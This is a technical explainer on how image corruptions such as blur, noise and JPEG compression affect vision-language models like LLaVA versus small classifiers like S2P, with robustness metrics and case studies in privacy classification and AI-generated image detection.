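# Why large vision-language models can be more stable under image corruption than small trained classifiers

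## What are the two kinds of system, and how does a corrupted image pass through them?

Blur, noise and heavy compression make image-recognition software less accurate. A large vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and writes an answer, sometimes loses less accuracy from such corruption than a small classifier trained for the task, even when the classifier is more accurate on clean images.

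*On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro, 2025) compared both kinds of system at labelling photographs private or public. The three vision-language models, with roughly 4 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), remained stable under compression, changes of light and random noise. But S2P, a classifier with about 24 million parameters, performed better than all three on clean photographs. S2P and LLaVA, the largest of the three vision-language models, are typical of the two designs.

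### Corruptions

A corruption is a function c that lowers the quality of an image x, producing c(x), without changing its correct label y. It is not designed to fool a particular network, unlike an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change computed to make a given classifier answer wrongly. Sketches or newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object are natural shifts, which involve no artificial damage to the image.

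*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, now the usual reference set. It applies 15 types of corruption from four families to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Family | Types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light; the graininess of light itself; bit errors |
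| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus; a frosted window; a fast-moving camera; a camera rushing towards its subject |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow; ice crystals on the lens; fog; strong daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions; stretching of small regions; enlargement of a low-resolution image; lossy compression |

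Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions. Severities can be compared only within a type. For example, fog often hides an object more than a brightness change of the same severity does. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could, so each image has its own fog cloud. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. They asked researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test networks on damage they haven't seen before.

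Researchers now use the same set to test vision-language models. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, evaluated three models on all 15 corruption types at severity 5. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, used 29 types.

### From pixels to a class

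Suppose that someone photographs a family on a sofa, slightly out of focus, and that software has to decide whether the picture is private.

A small classifier first passes the pixels through a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors of numbers called features. The encoder condenses the whole image into one vector, the pooled embedding. A head then turns that vector into a score for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

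Xompero and Cavallaro (2025), in *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities*, built S2P in nearly this way. Its encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image in many successive layers. The network had already been trained to recognise scenes on Places365, a dataset of photographs in 365 scene categories, and Xompero and Cavallaro kept all its weights fixed. For each photograph it produces 365 scores, one for each category, such as living room or beach. These scores take the place of the pooled embedding, since they describe the image as a whole and don't indicate where anything was. The head is a single layer that maps the 365 scores to two numbers, one for private and one for public. Its 732 parameters (365 × 2 weights and two offsets) are the only ones trained on the privacy labels.

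Newer classifiers often replace the convolutional network with a Vision Transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this model, which cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers of attention, which mixes information among them. An extra vector, the class token, passes through the same layers, and its final state is the pooled embedding. A new task needs only a new head of D × K weights, where D is the length of that vector and K is the number of classes. In the 86-million-parameter Base model, D is 768, so a head with two classes, private and public, has 1,536 weights.

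What the blur does to the decision takes one line of algebra. Let s be the 365 scene scores of the sharp photograph. Let w be the head's weights for "private" minus its weights for "public", and b the same difference between the offsets. S2P chooses "private" when

m = w·s + b

is positive. Blur smears edges and fine texture, so the encoder produces s + δ instead of s, and m becomes m + w·δ. The answer flips only if w·δ has the opposite sign to m and is larger in size. The size of m is the margin. A large change in the features can therefore be harmless if it runs at right angles to w, and a small one can flip the answer if it runs along w and the margin was thin.

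### From pixels to a written answer

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, which combines a vision encoder from the earlier model CLIP, a small connecting network called the projector, and the language model Vicuna, which comes in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Baia and colleagues ran the 13-billion version. The sizes below are for the 7-billion version, which has the same layout.

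The encoder takes in the family photograph at 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' formula, N = HW/P², gives 336 × 336 / 14² = 576 patches, which form the 24 × 24 grid described in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). Each patch becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers, which then passes through 24 layers of attention. The encoder outputs 576 image tokens of the same length. Because attention mixes information between patches, a token from the middle of the sofa also carries some information about the rest of the room.

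The projector converts each image token into a vector as long as the language model's word vectors, which have 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which presented the first LLaVA, used a single matrix W as the projector, so the tokens Z became H = WZ. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a non-linear function between them. Vicuna then receives the 576 converted tokens and the words of the question as one sequence and processes it in 32 layers, a count given in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). It then assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment.

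Baia and colleagues asked the models, "Is this image likely to contain private information? Answer [Yes] or [No]." A simple rule counts a "Yes" from LLaVA as private. Blur does not change the words of the question, so it can affect the decision only through the 576 image tokens. It alters nearly all of them, because a defocused lens affects the whole frame. If the model always writes its most probable word, its answer stays the same as long as the blur does not change which of "Yes" and "No" is more probable, so a vision-language model has a margin too. But it has no fixed vector w, because the weight that each image token receives depends on the other tokens and on the wording of the question.

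LLaVA-1.5's layout is common. Piórczyński and colleagues worked with three more recent models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Ovis2, which all pass the full sequence of image tokens through a projector into a language model.

### Contrastive models

LLaVA's encoder comes from a third design, which shares features with both of the others. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a single vector. In the version from which LLaVA-1.5 takes its encoder, both vectors have 768 numbers. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs and raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of each image with its own text, while lowering it for every mismatched pair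 in the batch. Models trained this way are called contrastive models, and they do not generate text.

To classify the family photograph with CLIP, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "a private photo" and "a public photo". The text encoder turns the sentences into vectors t₁ and t₂, and the image encoder turns the photograph into a vector v. The probability of class k is then

p(k) = exp(τ cos(v, t_k)) / Σ_j exp(τ cos(v, t_j)),

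where τ is a scale that CLIP learned in training. Radford and colleagues note that this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. In other words, CLIP has a head, but sentences determine it and labelled images do not. When the photograph is out of focus, v moves and the text vectors stay where they were.

The term "vision-language model" has more than one meaning. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) counts contrastive models such as CLIP as one of three groups of vision-language models, next to generative models and generative models tuned to follow instructions. In the narrower sense, which excludes CLIP, a vision-language model is one that writes its answer.

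### How much of a model the task's labels train

S2P's designers trained only a head. A one-layer head that works on the features of a frozen encoder (one whose weights do not change) is called a linear probe. S2P is very close to a linear probe, but its features are scene scores rather than the longer vector from the layer beneath. Researchers also use linear probes as measuring tools. Chandhok and colleagues train one probe on the average of the tokens leaving a model's encoder and another on the average of the tokens leaving its projector. Comparing the probes' results with the model's written answer suggests where information about the image is lost.

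Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them on the labelled examples. This usually gives higher accuracy on the task than a probe, but it takes more computation. Radford and colleagues preferred probes for judging encoders because fine-tuning can hide what the encoder failed to learn in pretraining.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies between the two. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds a trainable correction BA, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with a rank r far smaller than d or k. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, the size found in CLIP's encoder, full fine-tuning trains 1,048,576 numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 trains 16,384. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged pretrained model.

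Zero-shot use involves no labelled examples of the task. The user describes the task in words, as a question to LLaVA or as sentences naming the classes for CLIP. The model may still have been trained on similar images, since a collection of 400 million image-text pairs may well contain photographs of families on sofas.

A large vision-language model can also be trained on the classification task. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA's projector on ordinary classification datasets, with each label written out as text. For comparison, they trained a linear head on CLIP, which has the same encoder.

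### Five differences at once

Set side by side, S2P and LLaVA-1.5 differ in all of the following:

1. Encoder: S2P has a convolutional network and about 24 million parameters in total; LLaVA-1.5 has a Vision Transformer of a size that comes to about 307 million for the encoder alone.
2. Pretraining data: S2P's encoder learned from photographs with scene labels; LLaVA-1.5 combines CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, the text behind Vicuna and about 1.2 million further examples that join the two.
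3. Readout (whatever turns features into an answer): one linear layer on one vector for S2P; a projector and a language model on 576 tokens for LLaVA-1.5.
4. Training on the task: private/public labels fitted S2P's 732 weights; LLaVA-1.5 had no such training.
5. Answer format: S2P always returns one of two classes; LLaVA-1.5 writes text, which a rule must convert into a class.

The last item can matter more than it seems to. When Baia and colleagues asked the yes/no question, LLaVA-1.5 answered in the required format, but MiniCPM gave no clear decision on 92% of the images in one dataset. The researchers had to count all such answers as private or all as public. Long lists of classes cause a different problem. Zhang, Unell and colleagues found that most of the public models they compared could not take ImageNet's 1,000 class names in one prompt.

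Replacing S2P with LLaVA-1.5 changes all five items at once, so any one of them, or several together, could cause a smaller loss of accuracy under blur. Researchers therefore dispute the cause and have proposed several.

One possible explanation for this stability is that the model makes little use of the image. Such a model gives the same answer whether the image is sharp or blurred, perhaps the answer that the question alone would suggest. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that consistently poor output can get a high score for consistency. Another possible explanation is the breadth of the pretraining data, which may have included many imperfect pictures. Radford and colleagues suggested both broad pretraining data and supervision by language as possible reasons for CLIP's stability under natural shifts.

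The difference may also come from the readout. A small head trained on a few thousand clean photographs may be fragile because its margins are thin or because its weights lie along the directions in which corruption moves the features. Alternatively, the larger model's 576 image tokens may give it distributed cues, meaning evidence spread over so many parts of the image that losing some of it does not change the answer. Language and generative training may also help, because learning to describe images in words may favour semantic generalisation, which is recognition that depends more on what a thing is and less on the texture and sharpness of the picture.

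## How is stability under corruption measured?

Which model counts as more robust can depend on the measure. In an invented example, a classifier and a vision-language model (VLM) sort photographs into four equally common kinds of room. The classifier is right on 96% of the sharp photographs and 88% of blurred copies, while the VLM is right on 74% and 70%. The VLM looks more stable because its accuracy drops by 4 points rather than 8, but the classifier is still 18 points more accurate on the blurred photographs.

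A is accuracy on clean images, A′ is accuracy on the same images after corruption, and g is the accuracy of guessing, which is 25% here. The error rates are E = 1 − A and E′ = 1 − A′. Some measures also need a reference model, whose accuracy here falls from 70% to 50% under corruption.

| Measure | Formula | Classifier | VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | A − A′ | 8 points | 4 points |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | A′ / A | 91.7% | 94.6% |
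| Share kept above chance | (A′ − g) / (A − g) | 88.7% | 91.8% |
| Corruption error | E′ / E′(reference) | 24% | 60% |
| Increase in error, against the reference | (E′ − E) / (E′(reference) − E(reference)) | 40% | 20% |

Only the corruption error, for which lower is better, favours the classifier.

### Accuracy kept, and the floor beneath it

*RobustFormer* (2024), a paper on noise-resistant training for images and video, writes the share of accuracy kept as 1 − (A − A′)/A, which equals A′/A. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same ratio to natural shifts. It recommends the ratio for models with roughly similar clean accuracy, but the two models in the invented case are 22 points apart.

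The ratio also overstates the stability of models that score close to chance, because corruption doesn't make guessing less accurate. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore subtract chance accuracy from both accuracies in *ChEF*, a framework for testing multimodal models. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, LLaVA scored 46.55%, while guessing would score 35.80%. If a corruption lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 5 points, the model would keep 89% of its accuracy but only 53% of its accuracy above chance.

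Sometimes even chance is too low a floor. The wording of a question can give away the answer, and a language model may then do well with no picture at all. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, remove the image, measure the remaining accuracy A∅, and define

visual gain = A − A∅

relative corruption error = (A − A′) / visual gain.

A relative corruption error of 100% means that the model does only as well with the corrupted image as with no image. Above 100%, it does worse than with no image.

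In the room task every photograph comes with the same question, so a model that cannot see the picture gets at most 25%. The visual gain is 71 points for the classifier and 49 for the VLM, and the relative corruption error is 8/71 = 11% and 4/49 = 8%. Here the measure is one minus the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps. It becomes informative when the questions vary. Suppose the VLM's 74% came from varied questions and it could answer 64% of them with no picture. Its visual gain would be 10 points, and the same 4-point drop would give a relative corruption error of 40%. A small drop can therefore mean that the image contributed little. The measure becomes erratic as the visual gain approaches zero, although the gain stayed above 7 points in all of Saxena and colleagues' tests.

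### Errors against a reference model

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a single number for 15 types of corruption that differ in difficulty. For a network f and a corruption type c, they add up the error rates at the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

CE(f, c) = Σ_s E(f, s, c) / Σ_s E(AlexNet, s, c).

The mean of this corruption error over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. It counts all errors on corrupted images, so a network that is very accurate on clean images can have a good mCE even if it loses a lot. To measure the loss alone, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error first:

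Relative CE(f, c) = Σ_s (E(f, s, c) − E_clean(f)) / Σ_s (E(AlexNet, s, c) − E_clean(AlexNet)).

In their results, the two measures differ widely for ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network than AlexNet. Its clean error was 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE was 76.7%, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. But its relative mCE was 105%, so its error rate rose slightly more than AlexNet's did under corruption. Relative CE differs from Saxena and colleagues' relative corruption error, which divides by visual gain and needs no reference model.

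Errors are divided by AlexNet's because severity levels are not comparable across corruption types. Benchmark designers set the levels separately for each type, for instance by choosing the width of a blur or the density of fog. In VLM-RobustBench, the mildest glass blur lowered nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest darkening lowered them by 1.6. The levels also differ between benchmarks. Saxena and colleagues calibrated their own three levels, so their "high" is not equivalent to Hendrycks and Dietterich's severity 5.

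A reference model corrects for this only in part, because a corruption that AlexNet handles well can be hard for a Vision Transformer. Changing the reference also changes the weight of every corruption in the average. Saxena and colleagues used the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each of their two test sets as the reference, Gemma-3-12B on one and Molmo2-8B on the other. Their mCE values therefore cannot be compared with values based on AlexNet.

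### Changed answers

Another approach compares a model's answers with each other and leaves the correct label out. The rate of changed answers is

C = P(f(c(x)) ≠ f(x)),

the probability that the model's answer to the corrupted image differs from its answer to the clean one.

Accuracy is a poor guide to C. The accuracy drop is the share of images that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right, and these can cancel. With the invented figures, the classifier must have changed its answer on between 8% and 16% of the photographs, while the VLM could have changed its answer on anywhere from 4% to 56%. At the upper end, 30% of the photographs go from right to wrong and 26% from wrong to right, so the VLM's accuracy still falls by only 4 points. The model with the smaller drop may therefore have far less stable answers.

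*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the extreme form of this in tests of 13 VLMs, where mild corruption could raise accuracy through unstable changes from wrong to correct answers. The paper also points out that a model can keep its answer while the probability of that answer falls, which neither accuracy nor C measures.

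Published stability measures differ in what they count. Hendrycks and Dietterich's flip probability measures how often a model's top answer changes across a sequence of more than 30 slightly altered frames. It compares each frame with the one before it, or with the clean image for noise. On sequences that gradually rescale the picture, the network ResNet-18 changed its top answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Saxena and colleagues count only changes from right to wrong. A model that gives the same answer to every image gets a perfect score on both measures.

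### Why a point lost at 96% is not a point lost at 74%

The harder problem is that the two models start from different clean accuracies. Their margins show why this matters. Let m be the score of the correct class minus the score of its strongest rival, so that the answer is right when m is positive. Suppose that m follows a normal distribution over the images, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

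A = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Reading the formula backwards gives z = Φ⁻¹(A), the probit of the accuracy, which is the distance of the average image from a wrong answer, in standard deviations. An accuracy of 96% corresponds to z = 1.75, and 74% to z = 0.64.

If a corruption lowers the average margin of both models by 0.35 standard deviations, the classifier falls to z = 1.40, or 91.9% accuracy, and the VLM falls to z = 0.29, or 61.5%. The classifier loses 4 points and the VLM loses more than 12 from the same shift, because a model near 100% accuracy has fewer images close to the decision boundary, and so fewer answers that flip, than a model in the middle of the scale.

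Another corruption might spread the margins out and shrink every z to 0.7 of its value. The classifier would then lose 7.0 points and the VLM 6.6. The rate for converting points near the ceiling into points in the middle therefore depends on how the corruption changes the margins.

In the invented result, the classifier's z fell by 0.58 and the VLM's by 0.12. The classifier lost nearly five times as much as the VLM on this scale, but only twice as much in percentage points. To judge whether the VLM's loss was unusual, we also need to know how much an ordinary model with 74% clean accuracy would have lost.

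### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that supplies this comparison. For a model f,

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_clean(f)),

where β(x) is the accuracy on shifted images that one expects from an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. They estimated β from 78 standard ImageNet classifiers, trained without any technique for improving robustness. A model with ρ = 0 does as well as its clean accuracy predicts, and a positive ρ is effective robustness.

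When each classifier is a point on a graph, with clean accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, the points lie close to a curve. The curve becomes almost straight when both axes use the probit or the very similar logit, ln(A/(1 − A)). On the logit scale the baseline is

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where expit is the inverse of the logit, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through raw percentages must fail somewhere if the models differ widely. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that a line on the probit scale held over a range of 60 percentage points. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), the R² of the ImageNet fit (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) rises from 0.984 on raw accuracies to 0.995 on the probit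 scale and 0.996 on the logit scale. The gain need not reflect anything deep. According to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), two straight pieces joined together fit raw accuracies almost exactly as well as the probit line does.

The result for the invented models depends entirely on the line that ordinary models follow under this blur. Here are three possible lines, with z for the clean probit and z′ for the blurred one:

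| Line for ordinary models | Expected accuracy, classifier | Expected accuracy, VLM | ρ, classifier | ρ, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z′ = z − 0.35 | 91.9% | 61.5% | −3.9 | +8.5 |
| z′ = 0.7z | 89.0% | 67.4% | −1.0 | +2.6 |
| z′ = 0.59z + 0.15 | 88.2% | 70.2% | −0.2 | −0.2 |

If the baseline is z′ = z − 0.35, the VLM is far more robust than its clean accuracy predicts. If it is z′ = 0.59z + 0.15, the VLM's small loss is what any model with its clean accuracy would show. The four accuracies are not enough to tell which line is correct. That requires running many ordinary classifiers on the same blurred images and fitting a line to their results.

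### Why each corruption needs its own line

A line fitted on new photographs or sketches will not do for blur, because the slope belongs to the shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, show this for a simple case with two classes, normally distributed data and linear classifiers. If a shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the spread of the data by γ, and otherwise moves the class means in a random direction, then

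Φ⁻¹(A′) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(A),

and the approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. Two shifts with different α/γ have different lines.

For some corruptions, the linear relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy is weak. Miller and colleagues tested many classifiers on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The R² was 0.990 for fog but 0.44 for Gaussian noise. They suspected this was because the noise has the same strength in every direction of pixel space, whereas real images vary much more in some directions than in others. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, the R² rose to 0.93. Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy under plain Gaussian noise, and ρ is not very informative when the line it is measured from fits poorly. The trends were closer to linear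 for corrupted ImageNet images, so the problem may be milder there.

Taori and colleagues caution that the baseline for other shifts may follow a different trend and depend on more than clean accuracy. They fitted a separate line for corruptions. Among models outside the standard group, effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (r = 0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of test photographs.

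The choice of clean images matters too. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of images with captions, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. With ImageNet as the clean test, the YFCC models looked more robust. With a clean test drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models did. A model scores lower on clean images unlike those it learned from, so the line predicts too little for it and ρ comes out too high. Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean tests at once:

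β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b).

On CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, this cut the average effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models from 3.9 points to 0.6.

Shi and colleagues studied natural shifts, but the bias comes from the clean test, so it should also appear under corruption. It would affect the privacy comparison, for example, because only S2P was trained on the privacy labels. LLaVA-1.5's lower clean accuracy on those photographs would lower its expected accuracy under blur, making it look more robust than it is.

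## Do large vision-language models lose less accuracy in direct comparisons?

In several direct tests, large VLMs lose fewer points of accuracy under corruption than small trained classifiers do, though they usually start from lower accuracy on clean images. How much less they lose depends on the corruption and on what else differs between the two systems. One very large gap, in the detection of AI-generated images, is probably due to a scoring error.

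### Private and public photographs

Baia and colleagues ran their corruption test on the 1,796 test photographs of PrivacyAlert, a set collected from Flickr. Only 450 of them are labelled "private", so a program that always answers "public" is right 75% of the time. The researchers therefore relied on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of private and public photographs that a model classifies correctly. Always answering "public" gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

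| Clean photographs | Private recognised | Public recognised | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2P | 63.1% | 87.7% | 75.4% | 81.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.3% | 57.4% | 73.4% | 65.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 42.9% | 90.7% | 66.8% | 78.7% |

S2P leads LLaVA by 2 points in balanced accuracy and by 16 in plain accuracy. LLaVA labelled about 54% of the photographs private, more than twice the true share, so it mislabelled many public ones. The near tie in balanced accuracy makes the robustness test easier to interpret, because both models start about equally far from 100% and from chance. On IPD, a larger privacy dataset, S2P led LLaVA by 9 points, but Baia and colleagues tested corruption only on PrivacyAlert. They left MiniCPM out of that test because of its weak results on clean images.

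Xompero and Cavallaro trained S2P's head on about 3,100 PrivacyAlert photographs and kept the version that did best on about 1,900 others. Because the encoder stayed frozen, any accuracy S2P loses under noise comes from changes in the scene scores and from the way the head combines them.

Baia and colleagues applied four kinds of corruption at several strengths, before each model resized the image.

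| Corruption | Range | LLaVA-1.5 | Phi-3.5-Vision | S2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 100 down to 25 | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Brightness (gamma) | 0.1 to 10; 1 means no change | Stable | Stable, with more unclear answers | Falls after large changes, mainly darkening |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation up to 0.40 | Stable | More sensitive than LLaVA | Falls when the noise is heavy |
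| Salt noise (random bright specks) | Five strengths | Falls | More sensitive than LLaVA | Falls when the noise is heavy |

LLaVA thus has an advantage over S2P under Gaussian noise and in dark pictures. Neither has a clear advantage under JPEG compression, and salt noise hurts both. Baia and colleagues plot these results as curves, from which the ranking is easier to read than the number of points lost.

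Part of Phi-3.5-Vision's apparent stability comes from the rule that converts its text answers into classes. On the clean photographs, 127 answers contained no clear yes or no, and Baia and colleagues counted them as private. An answer such as "unable to determine" therefore counted as correct whenever the photograph was private. Comparing the scores under this rule and its opposite shows that 77 of the 127 photographs were private and 50 public. Counting the unclear answers as private rather than public raised balanced accuracy from 60.1% to 66.8%. At the strongest Gaussian noise, the number of unclear answers rose to 601, a third of the test set.

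Most of LLaVA's changed answers went from public to private, and nearly all the photographs it had correctly called private stayed private. This is reassuring for someone who wants to protect private pictures. It is weaker evidence that the model still recognised their content, because LLaVA already tended to answer "private" on clean images. A model with that tendency could keep a high score on private photographs after losing much of the visual evidence.

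### One encoder, several readouts

S2P and LLaVA differ in five ways, and the privacy results do not show which difference matters. Chandhok and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They added a probe on the language model's output to their probes on the encoder and projector, and compared all three with the written answer. The encoder probe is a small trained classifier with the same encoder and pretraining images as the VLM.

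The test used Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects. The models had to name the central object from a list of possible answers, and a program matched each reply to the closest class name. Chandhok and colleagues chose seven corruptions that affect VLMs more than most other corruptions do: Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise, motion and defocus blur, and snow. The table gives accuracy on the clean images and average accuracy over the seven corruptions.

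| Model | Probe on encoder | Probe on projector | Probe on language model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 57.6 → 57.5 | 38.0 → 38.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 95.0 → 90.5 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 91.0 → 87.7 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| LLaVA-NEXT (7B) | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 | 94.1 → 87.3 |

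In all four models, the written answer loses fewer accuracy points than the encoder probe, but the probe is still more accurate under each of the seven corruptions.

The two BLIP models provide little evidence about robustness. BLIP-2 was not tuned to follow instructions, and most of its written answers were already wrong on clean images. Its average accuracy stays steady under corruption, but individual results range from 34.5% under uniform noise to 40.0% under snow. InstructBLIP's written answers lose only half a point of accuracy, but the probe on its language model loses 4.5 points, more than the probe on its encoder does. Corruption therefore removed information inside InstructBLIP, but this barely affected its written accuracy, which was already 25 points below the probe's.

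The two LLaVA models answer well enough for a real comparison. Several measures from the previous section can be applied to them.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5, encoder probe | LLaVA-1.5, written answer | LLaVA-NEXT, encoder probe | LLaVA-NEXT, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 6.0 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 93.8% | 96.9% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| Fall in the probit z | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
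| Errors after corruption, as a multiple of clean errors | 2.9 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Accuracy after corruption | 90.8% | 87.4% | 89.7% | 87.3% |

Written answers lose less accuracy than the probes on every measure. The difference is wider on the probit scale than in percentage points because the probes start near 100%. For LLaVA-NEXT, the raw difference is under one percentage point. Its written answers are 4 points more accurate than LLaVA-1.5's on clean images, but accuracy is almost the same on corrupted ones. Chandhok and colleagues fitted no baseline for these images, so the models' effective robustness is unknown.

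A language prior doesn't explain the high scores. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, answered 8.7% of the questions correctly without an image, compared with 6.6% for guessing. LLaVA-1.5 therefore gains 81.5 points from the image. Its relative corruption error is 3.4%, compared with 6.7% for the encoder probe if chance is used as the probe's baseline.

LLaVA-1.5's written answers lost less accuracy than the encoder probe under impulse noise (4.7 points versus 9.0) and motion blur (0.2 versus 3.6). Under snow, the written answers' accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.6%. The encoder probe's lead shrank from 6.6 points on clean images to 2.3 under impulse noise. Stronger noise might put the written answers ahead, but Chandhok and colleagues do not break their results down by severity.

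They also conclude that the projector is a weak point, especially in the LLaVA models, because the probe after it loses the most accuracy. The table supports this only modestly. The loss grows from 6.0 points at the encoder to 6.5 at the projector in LLaVA-1.5, and from 7.6 to 8.4 in LLaVA-NEXT. BLIP-2's loss grows by a similar amount, from 2.8 to 3.6, although its connecting module is more elaborate. Most of the difference between the two families is already present in their encoders. In LLaVA-1.5 the loss then halves inside the language model, to 3.3 points. Chandhok and colleagues suspect this is because visual information reaches the answer poorly, so damage to it does too.

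### Detecting AI-generated images

Programs that distinguish photographs from AI-generated images have to cope with compression and resizing because social networks do both. The strongest result for a VLM in this field comes from *RAVID* (Keita, Bougueffa Eutamene and colleagues, 2025), which compares its own system, also called RAVID, with the detector C2P-CLIP.

C2P-CLIP adapts CLIP's image encoder by matching training images with captions that include a word such as "Camera" for real pictures or "Deepfake" for generated ones. It has about 304 million parameters, so it is small only in comparison with a VLM. RAVID adapts a CLIP encoder in the same way and uses it to search a database of labelled images for the 13 most similar to the test image. OpenFlamingo, a VLM, receives these images with their labels, followed by the test image, and writes "real" or "fake".

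On clean images from 19 test sets, RAVID scored 93.85% and C2P-CLIP 93.79%. After mild Gaussian blur (σ = 1), RAVID scored 89.6% and C2P-CLIP 55.4%. Their averages across three blur strengths and five JPEG compression levels were 80.3% and 63.4%, respectively.

Almost all of the gap comes from eight test sets whose fakes were made by DALL-E and diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. On the other eleven sets, the two detectors average 82.0% and 81.6% over the same eight degradations. On the eight DALL-E and diffusion sets, C2P-CLIP averages 11.9% after mild blur, and it scores 1.2% on one of them.

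Blur could not have lowered C2P-CLIP's accuracy to 1.2% just by moving all of its scores to one side of the decision threshold. A detector that calls every image real is still right half the time on a set that is half real, and these eight sets appear to be half real. OpenFlamingo scored exactly 50.00% on each of them when it received a single retrieved image, as a program that always gives the same answer would.

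The figures fit a scoring error better. C2P-CLIP's 64 scores on these sets after blur or compression are all multiples of 0.1, while RAVID's include values such as 97.25. Steps of 0.05 fit tests on 2,000 images and steps of 0.1 fit tests on 1,000, so C2P-CLIP's scores seem to cover only half of each set. Suppose that each one is the share of generated images that C2P-CLIP missed. Subtracting it from 100 then gives the share that it caught. If RAVID caught the same share, its accuracy on the real photographs must be twice its overall accuracy minus that share. At the strongest blur (σ = 3) this gives:

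| Test set | C2P-CLIP's published score | 100 minus that score | RAVID's accuracy | Implied accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion | 47.8 | 52.2 | 70.30 | 88.4 |
| Latent diffusion, 200 steps with guidance | 35.3 | 64.7 | 75.70 | 86.7 |
| GLIDE, 50 steps | 40.4 | 59.6 | 74.25 | 88.9 |
| DALL-E | 13.7 | 86.3 | 87.25 | 88.2 |

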